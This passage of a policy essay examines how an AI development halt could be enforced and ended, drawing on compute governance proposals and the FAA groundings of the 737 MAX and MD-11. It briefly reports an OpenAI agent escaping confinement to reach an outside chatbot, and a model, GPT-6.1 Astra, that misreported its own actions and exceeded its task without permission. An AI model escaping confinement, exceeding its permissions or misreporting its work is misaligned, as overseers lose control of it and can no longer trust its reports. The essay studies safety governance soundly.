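Lutnick's letter relied on export law, which would not obviously let him stop an American company from training a model at home. The House bills would fill part of that gap. With the power in place, an official could send the same order to every large American developer in one afternoon. It would be harder to know whether they had all complied or whether the order had missed a developer.

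Most proposals would have officials look for large clusters of chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of computing. (One author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause.) They prefer measuring computing to testing a model's abilities because tests can miss dangers nobody thought to test for, and because officials can act before the model exists.

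Proposals reportedly often set a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations for a training run and give special scrutiny to clusters that can perform 10²⁰ operations a second. Such a cluster would reach the ceiling in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed. At a third of full speed, which is more realistic, it would take about three and a half days. An inspector who came once a month would usually arrive after the run had finished, so officials would need to register clusters beforehand or build limits into the machines.

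The threshold for clusters also leaves a gap, because a cluster a tenth of that size would escape the scrutiny and could finish the same run in about five weeks. Developers keep finding ways to get more performance from the same computing, so any fixed ceiling gradually becomes too high. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the ceiling, using capability tests to estimate how much computing a given level of performance now needs.

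### Which tools exist

Barnett and colleagues at MIRI listed 35 measures that a halt might use and graded how ready the technology for each was in July 2025. They saw no technological hurdle to 15 of them and thought 12 needed significant work. The other eight lacked even working prototypes. Some of the most important measures for a halt were:

| What officials must control | No technological hurdle | Significant work needed | No working prototype |
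|---|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centres | Moving chips into a few registered data centres | Chips that report their own location |
| How many chips exist | Spotting new factories, checking that a factory has shut | Restricting equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| What chips are doing | Limits on computing, controls at the data centre | Defining dangerous abilities, choosing which data centres to watch | Controls built into chips, monitoring by software |
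| Who has the models | Limiting open releases | Guarding weights against theft | Models that run only on particular hardware |

These are preliminary judgements by people who favour a halt, and some may be out of date. A good grade also doesn't mean anyone has done the work. Nothing technical prevents officials from inspecting data centres regularly, for example, but no government seems to have inspectors who routinely check what companies are training. The limits on computing are further along, since the EU's AI Act already uses them to decide which models need extra scrutiny, but they trigger legal duties for developers rather than a shutdown.

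Four of the eight measures without prototypes depend on special features inside the chips. These features appeal to people who want a fast halt because they could work without an inspector present. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip stops working unless its owner regularly obtains a new licence. Officials could then halt a cluster by withholding new licences, if the owner couldn't tamper with the chips.

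### How long chip controls would take

Barnett and colleagues do not say how long these features would take to develop. Al Ramiah and colleagues say only that some of their mechanisms, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready for use. American legislators have been more hopeful about the simplest feature, location verification. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would have required it for advanced chips for export within 180 days of enactment. A location check is much easier to build than a remote switch that withstands an owner determined to break it.

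Even a finished design would take time to have much effect, because it would apply mainly to new chips. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts that the computing available for AI will grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every chip made from tomorrow had a reliable switch, chips without one would still provide about a third of all AI computing after a year and a tenth after two, and they could still train anything they can train today. If engineers needed two years to design the switch, chips without one would provide ten times as much computing as they do now by the time the first chip with a switch was made.

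Barnett and colleagues suggest a blunter alternative, a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories make the most advanced chips. Satellite images and electricity use would show whether a factory had shut, so rival governments could check without trusting each other. Few people would have to obey such a stop order, and customers could keep using the chips they had.

But the moratorium would do little in an emergency, because every existing model would keep running. Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough, even if nobody controlled the existing chips. By the forecasts they cite, the world had about five times as much AI computing in December 2026 as when they wrote, so their estimate of decades now looks optimistic.

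### What AI workers asked governments to build

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of the most advanced AI development, as AI systems do more of that development themselves. The tools are meant for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,324 signatories when Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, listed some of them, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

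The request leaves open which tools governments should build. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that it is about preparing for future coordination and does not call for a slowdown now. This position is close to the argument for the Off Switch, but it comes from people whose companies would have to obey an order to stop. Their signatures are good evidence that insiders think the means to slow down together don't exist yet, but weaker evidence that their companies would welcome a halt. A company can want governments to have such a tool and still hope they never use it.

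### Washington and Beijing in December 2026

China and the United States agreed during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government calls it AI, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both.

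Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the first round of talks that month, and the governments scheduled the next for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. No public account of the results seems to have appeared by early December.

As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel, which incidents they would report or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

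A working channel could still save time. OpenAI and Hugging Face took days to realise that they were probably investigating the same attack, although both are based in the United States. A similar attack that crossed the Pacific would probably take longer to trace. An alert would speed up detection, but it would not require anyone to stop.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's remarks in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the meeting included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military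 AI*. Human involvement is far easier to promise than a halt, because neither side has to give up any computing.

Slower progress on a simpler subject suggests how long a detailed agreement might take. After the September visit, Beijing said the US and Chinese armed forces were working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. They were still trying to finish it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). On 3 December Trump and Xi were days from their fourth meeting of the year, expected at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

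Britain takes over the G20 presidency in December, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes the group will agree a wider pact on common AI standards at its Manchester summit in November 2027. He would need American and Chinese approval, according to *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's summary of reporting by Politico. Even if he succeeds on time, agreeing the standards will have taken a year, before anyone builds a way to check a halt.

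### "China's not going to stop"

Brett Guthrie, a Republican representative from Kentucky, thinks a worldwide pause on AI is the wrong goal, but he wants companies to be able to switch off a system that goes rogue. "China's not going to stop", he told a technology conference on 8 October, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. He said a global pause would be hard to enforce and could leave the United States behind. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the AI Kill Switch Act, agreed that slowing AI development was not an option. Both men support stopping a single dangerous system in an emergency, but not the whole industry.

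Statements by some Chinese experts support Guthrie's view. On 30 November, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, published essays urging more caution in developing AI. At a forum in Hong Kong soon afterwards, Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said that development mattered above all and that China should not restrict its industry unnecessarily, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued that scientific evidence and the market should set the pace, not calls from powerful people with interests at stake.

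But Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals, and Gong wants compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. Chinese experts at the forum also favoured working with the United States on safety. An agreement to stop the kind of systems Gao describes therefore seems more likely than a general halt, though neither he nor Gong decides Chinese policy.

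Guthrie's claim is strongest if it means that China would not copy an American halt out of goodwill. It is much less certain that China would refuse to stop if the United States stopped too, because Washington does not appear to have made that offer. Trump says he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a Chinese official could easily argue that America will not stop. But Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative quoted by VOA, wants Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

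#### Can rivals check each other?

People who think a mutual halt is possible reply that governments would not need to trust each other, because frontier training needs a vast number of chips from very few factories. Inspection need not be perfect. Suppose a country that secretly continues gains *G* if it goes unnoticed and loses *L* if it is caught, and inspectors catch it with probability *d*. Cheating has a positive expected gain only if (1 − *d*)*G* is greater than *dL*. If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, the gain must be more than nine times the loss.

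That reasoning works well for an ordinary commercial advantage. It fails if a government believes that secretly building the most powerful AI would give it lasting dominance over its rival, since no penalty would seem large enough to deter it. The belief that makes AI seem worth halting can therefore make cheating more tempting, unless the government also expects to lose control of what it builds.

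A complete shutdown would be fairly easy to check. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and an inspector could see the power consumption fall. A halt on training alone would be harder to check, because a data centre also uses a lot of power to answer customers' questions. But a complete shutdown would also switch off the services that hospitals and businesses depend on.

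The supply of chips may also become less concentrated. On 16 November the US government extended its export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, and China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese customers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can buy under licence, as China builds its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If he is right, there is still time to use the chokepoint, but each new restriction gives China a stronger reason to stop depending on American chips.

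A government could also try to stop a rival without its agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), one of the plans that Barnett and colleagues assess, relies on states threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. Sabotage might be quick, but the targeted country could treat it as an act of war.

Guthrie is probably right that a worldwide halt could not begin soon. The checkability argument suggests that one could work later if both governments wanted it and limited it to very large runs. The argument applies poorly to smaller runs and post-training, which have produced many recent gains.

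### Copies beyond recall

When a model's weights are public, officials have nobody they can order to shut down every copy. Suppose a company publishes a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The file is a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Eight H200 chips have just enough memory to hold it, so anyone with one suitable server could run it. A government that noticed a danger the next morning could order websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop hosting it. That would deter casual users, but people who had already saved the file could keep running it.

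The tools for finding large training runs are little help here, because eight chips can sit unnoticed in an ordinary office. Barnett and colleagues say that no working prototype exists for monitoring personal computers, and they warn that controlling dangerous AI after its release would be much more invasive and perhaps impossible. Stolen copies are even harder to trace, because a thief has no reason to reveal that he has the weights and the company may not know about the theft.

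Before the weights are published, though, the order is simple to obey, because the company only has to refrain from uploading a file. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to limiting open releases and consider such limits essential to most plans for a halt. The difficulty is political. Customers outside the United States saw Washington switch off Fable 5 in an evening, and open-weight models appeal to them partly because nobody can switch those off. Even Anthropic, which often warns about the dangers of AI, says it has never advocated banning open-weight models, according to Willison. An American ban would also not bind companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which publish their weights from China.

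A halt on large training runs would still limit how capable later open models could become, but people could keep using the existing ones and improve them with further training on a modest number of chips. Each powerful model a company publishes therefore raises the danger that would remain even if every developer obeyed an order to stop.

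## How a stop ends

Even when everyone receives and obeys an order to halt, the fault that prompted it is usually still there. The stop gives people time to repair the fault, and somebody then has to judge whether the repair is good enough. Aviation regulators have far more experience of this than AI companies do, and their best-documented case is the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX from the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Flight recorder data suggested that software called MCAS was involved. The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than the previous 737's, and in some steep manoeuvres they made the controls feel lighter than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by tilting the small wing at the tail, which pushed the nose down.

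The software relied on one sensor, which measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. On the Lion Air flight that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Whenever the pilots countered this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later (FAA, 2020).

On 7 November the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised checklist if this happened, but let the type keep flying. It had a reason to think the checklist would be enough, because another crew had met the same fault on the previous flight of the plane that crashed, switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed at their destination. The FAA called its directive an interim measure and told Boeing to fix the software. An internal FAA analysis that December, which a House committee made public a year later, estimated that the type would have about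 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed it. Because those crashes would be spread over several decades, a wait of some months may have looked tolerable.

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China ordered its airlines to stop flying the type the next day, according to Business Traveller's *Boeing 737 Max now grounded globally* (2019). Singapore barred it on 12 March, while the FAA still considered it safe, Fortune (2019) reported. Australia, Malaysia and Britain did the same that day, and an EU-wide ban took effect that evening. Canada followed on 13 March because the Ethiopian flight's climbs and dives resembled those of the Lion Air flight, and the United States issued an order hours later, according to DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019).

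The FAA knew more about the MAX than any other regulator, but it was among the last to ground it because it waited for evidence that connected the crashes. That evidence came on 13 March, from satellite tracking data and from wreckage showing that MCAS would have been active. Regulators abroad had largely relied on the FAA's original approval of the MAX, so they also had less to explain if they grounded it.

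### Twenty months of repairs

The FAA lifted its order on 18 November 2020, after 616 days. The grounding was the longest of a jetliner in American history, according to Levin's *FAA gives Boeing 737 Max the green light to fly again* (2020). The agency identified seven problems with the design, crew procedures and maintenance. The dates below come mostly from the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020).

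| Work | What it involved | Finished in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS software | Compares two sensors and ignores them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees; acts once per event; leaves pilots enough control to recover | Final software audit, 14 September |
| Flight computers | Each checks the other's commands to the tail | Final evaluation, 13 August |
| Flight tests | The FAA and Boeing flew the modified aircraft | Week of 29 June |
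| Wiring | Separates wires that ran too close together | Design approval, 17 November |
| Pilot training | Eight new or revised checklists, and training that crews from several countries tried out | Final requirements, 18 November |

The list of problems to fix grew during the work. Boeing began with the rules for when MCAS switches on and resets. The wider review then found a very unlikely computer fault that would have required pilots to react quickly, and wiring that broke the FAA's separation rules. The FAA does not blame either for the crashes, but it could hardly clear the aircraft without having them fixed. More than 40 of its staff worked on the review full-time, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it.

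After the order was lifted, airlines had to install the software, change the wiring, test both sensors on every aircraft and train their pilots before the MAX could carry passengers again. American Airlines carried the first US passengers on 29 December. Other countries made their own decisions. The European Union cleared the MAX in January 2021, and a Chinese airline first carried passengers on it again in January 2023, almost four years after China became the first country to ground it.

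In January 2020, ten months before the order ended, Boeing estimated that the stop would cost it more than $18 billion in total. In March 2019 analysts had expected the MAX to bring in about $30 billion a year, according to Fortune. Boeing kept building aircraft it could not deliver until it suspended production in January 2020, and 450 were waiting when the order ended, according to Business Traveler's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020).

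Costs on that scale put pressure on the people doing the checking. In November 2019 the FAA's head, Steve Dickson, told his staff he knew about the pressure to hurry and wanted them to take the time they needed. A month later the agency complained that Boeing's timetable was unrealistic, and Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive. The pandemic probably eased the pressure from March 2020, because airlines had little use for new aircraft.

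### Two later groundings

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. The panel filled an opening for an emergency exit that the airline did not need. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. Investigators later found that the four bolts meant to hold the panel had been missing.

The FAA first expected each inspection to take four to eight hours. It then had Boeing revise its instructions, and asked for results from 40 trial inspections before it would approve them. It approved a method on 24 January, and Alaska flew the type again two days later. But the FAA also stopped Boeing from increasing production of the MAX until it was satisfied with the company's quality control, and that limit stayed in place until October 2025. Improving the factory that had left out the bolts took 21 months, compared with 18 days for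 inspecting the aircraft.

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of a UPS MD-11 cargo jet, along with the pylon that attached it to the wing, broke away during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. Operators had already stopped flying MD-11s on Boeing's advice when the FAA made the grounding compulsory on 8 November, according to Broderick's *FAA Orders Immediate Inspections Of MD-11 Engine Pylons*. Six days later, the FAA extended the grounding to the older DC-10 and MD-10, which have similar pylons, according to AVweb's *FAA Expands MD-11 Grounding to DC-10 and MD-10*.

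The order grounded each aircraft until its operator had inspected and corrected it by a method the FAA had approved. But the cause was still under investigation, according to the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2025-23-53* (2025), so nobody yet knew what an inspection had to look for. UPS announced in January 2026 that it had retired its MD-11s. FedEx had told investors that it hoped to have its MD-11s flying again by the end of May.

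| | 737 MAX | 737 MAX 9 | MD-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from accident to FAA order | 3 days (135 from the first crash) | 1 day | 4 days |
| Time from order to lifting | 616 days | 18 days | No end date; still grounded after 7 weeks, at the end of 2025 |
| What had to happen first | New software, rewiring and pilot training | Inspect the panels and secure the bolts | Find the cause, then devise an inspection and a repair |

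The FAA imposed each of the three groundings within four days of the accident that prompted it, but the MAX's lasted 34 times as long as the MAX 9's. The MAX 9 returned sooner because its design was sound and airlines already had mechanics who could check its bolts. The MAX needed a new design, and no one could start repairing the MD-11 without first knowing what had caused its accident.

### The slowest job on the list

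A stop cannot safely end until people finish the longest sequence of jobs that must be done one after another, which project managers call the critical path. Suppose an AI company halts its training after an agent escapes. It needs six weeks to move the work to better-isolated computers, four weeks to build new monitoring, and two weeks to test them together. If it does the first two jobs at the same time, the halt lasts eight weeks. Hiring more people to build the monitoring in two weeks would not shorten the halt, because the move would still take six.

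If an outside auditor must also approve the restart, and recruiting one takes twelve weeks, the halt lasts at least twelve weeks. If the company had recruited its auditor before the escape, the halt would again last eight weeks, plus the time the audit takes. Preparation can therefore help a stop end sooner as well as begin sooner.

Meanwhile every week costs money, and the weekly cost tends to rise as customers leave and unsold products pile up. In principle, officials should lift a stop when the danger that another week of work would remove no longer justifies that week's cost. Past losses should not affect that decision, but a company that has lost $18 billion will probably argue as if they should.

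Orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire, so the commerce secretary would have to act to continue a stop rather than to end it. A stop as long as the MAX grounding would need a provisional order of 45 days and then seven periods of up to 90 days, each with its own finding. Expiry guards against a stop lasting longer than it is needed, but it also means an unrepaired system could restart at any of seven points if the secretary did nothing.

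### Safety cases

Boeing could check its repairs against existing rules on how heavy the controls must feel and how far apart wires must be. AI companies have few such rules, and sometimes they don't know what caused the fault.

When an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot in September 2026, staff knew which gap it had used. OpenAI later said the resulting halt lasted 11 days. GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to OpenAI's flagship, had a problem closer to the MD-11's. In internal tests it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more likely to go beyond its task without permission. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that OpenAI cancelled the release and hopes to train better models from the same base.

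The same day, 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required a safety case for every offshore oil installation since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

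A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. OpenAI's version covers only RL training, not the use or release of the finished model, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

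The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it. Bu (卜), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what happens next:

1. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissent, which looks for gaps and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to answer it.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
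3. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time during training, the run pauses automatically.
4. If somebody finds a new flaw that could invalidate the case, the company has to start a plan for pausing every run it affects.
5. After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes its findings.

The vetoes are clearances in Pressman and Wildavsky's sense, except that here the delay is deliberate.

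OpenAI says it is still working towards a safety case, and admits that making one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. Mowshowitz thinks the full list would be far better than current practice, but wouldn't be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He is wary of listing risks, presumably because a list covers only the risks that somebody has thought of. He would also give vetoes to the board and to ordinary technical staff, and count an AI's attempt to escape as an incident even when the controls block it.

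Safety cases have failed in other industries too. In 2006 a British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had finished a safety case for it the year before. The official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. A company paying for idle chips has at least as much reason to assume that its system is safe. In its argument for the September run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

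#### Evidence from a stopped system

The FAA had to make an exception to its own ban in the summer of 2020, because showing that the MAX was safe required test flights. AI companies have the same problem, because evidence about how a model behaves comes from running it. In August, OpenAI held back its largest run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence for going ahead. It also prioritized moving its safety and alignment research into upgraded environments while many other Astra jobs stayed paused, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A halt that banned all of this would also stop most of the work that could justify ending the halt.

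Some of what OpenAI has built for restarting should also make the next stop faster. It now requires an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent, and a system called Control Room can cut off any task within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. If Control Room fails, it blocks the models' answers until it works again. But indecision probably caused most of the delay in ending the September run, and Control Room does not remove it.

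#### Who approves the restart

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties have approved its safeguards. OpenAI's reviewers are its own executives, so they would not qualify. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, but if the court granted the request now, somebody would have to build an organisation able to approve the safeguards before the stop could end.

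People also disagree about how safe the training needs to be. Sean Heelan, a security researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, complains that OpenAI assumes the training must happen and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks the public expects a guarantee that training will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and that any difficulty in giving one is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, but not if the damage could be unlimited. By Heelan's standard, the September halt might not have ended after 11 days.

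### Catching up after a pause

A Boeing 737 MAX in storage was the same aircraft in 2020 as in 2019. AI may be different, because during a halt factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep finding better ways to use them. When the halt ended, companies could use all the new chips and methods at once. People who worry about this call the unused capacity an overhang. Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2023, writing that developing powerful AI sooner would probably make its arrival more gradual, partly because less spare computing would have built up.

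Suppose that the computing available for AI grows tenfold every two years, as the forecasts that Barnett and colleagues cite imply, and that a halt does not slow this growth.

| Length of pause | Growth in available computing by the end |
|---|---|
| 11 days (OpenAI, September 2026) | 3.5 per cent |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's delay to new pretraining) | 14 per cent |
| One year | About 3 times |
| Two years | 10 times |

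The worry is therefore negligible for the pauses that companies have made so far, and serious for a halt of a year or more. (OpenAI complained that its own pause had a competitive cost, and Anthropic says its six-week delay had nothing to do with any safety incident.)

A two-year halt would still leave AI less capable than it would otherwise have been. Suppose the largest training run in two years could use ten times as many chips as today's, and better methods normally double each chip's productivity every year. Without a halt, that run would have 40 times the effective computing of today's. If productivity only doubled over the two years of a halt, because researchers couldn't test ideas at full scale, the run after it would have 20 times. But companies would go from today's level to 20 times as much in a single step, without the intermediate models whose smaller failures might have served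 as warnings, as the July attack on Hugging Face did.

Companies buy many of their chips to train larger models, so they would presumably buy fewer during a halt, and chips might not pile up. But they would still need chips to serve their customers, and could use those for training once the halt ended. Barnett and colleagues' moratorium on making AI chips would address the buildup directly.

A halt can also end in stages. American airspace reopened gradually over several weeks in 2001, and in 2020 the FAA individually inspected every 737 MAX that Boeing had built during the grounding. Officials could let the largest permitted AI training run double every few months and ask for a new safety case each time. A twentyfold increase would take four or five doublings, so companies would still see most of the intermediate models.

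Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have proposed something similar for ordinary times. Before a model passed each set level of ability, its company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate, starting with its ability to keep monitoring the model. Ability would be measured partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels. A staged exit needs an authority that can still hold companies back after the emergency, when they are most impatient and own the most unused chips.

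An abrupt step may still be safer than a gradual one if people have used the stop well. Two years might be enough to develop monitoring that works on far more capable models, or to train inspectors. That depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from existing models. If the problems appear only in models that nobody has built yet, companies could face the same danger after two years of study, but with ten times the chips.
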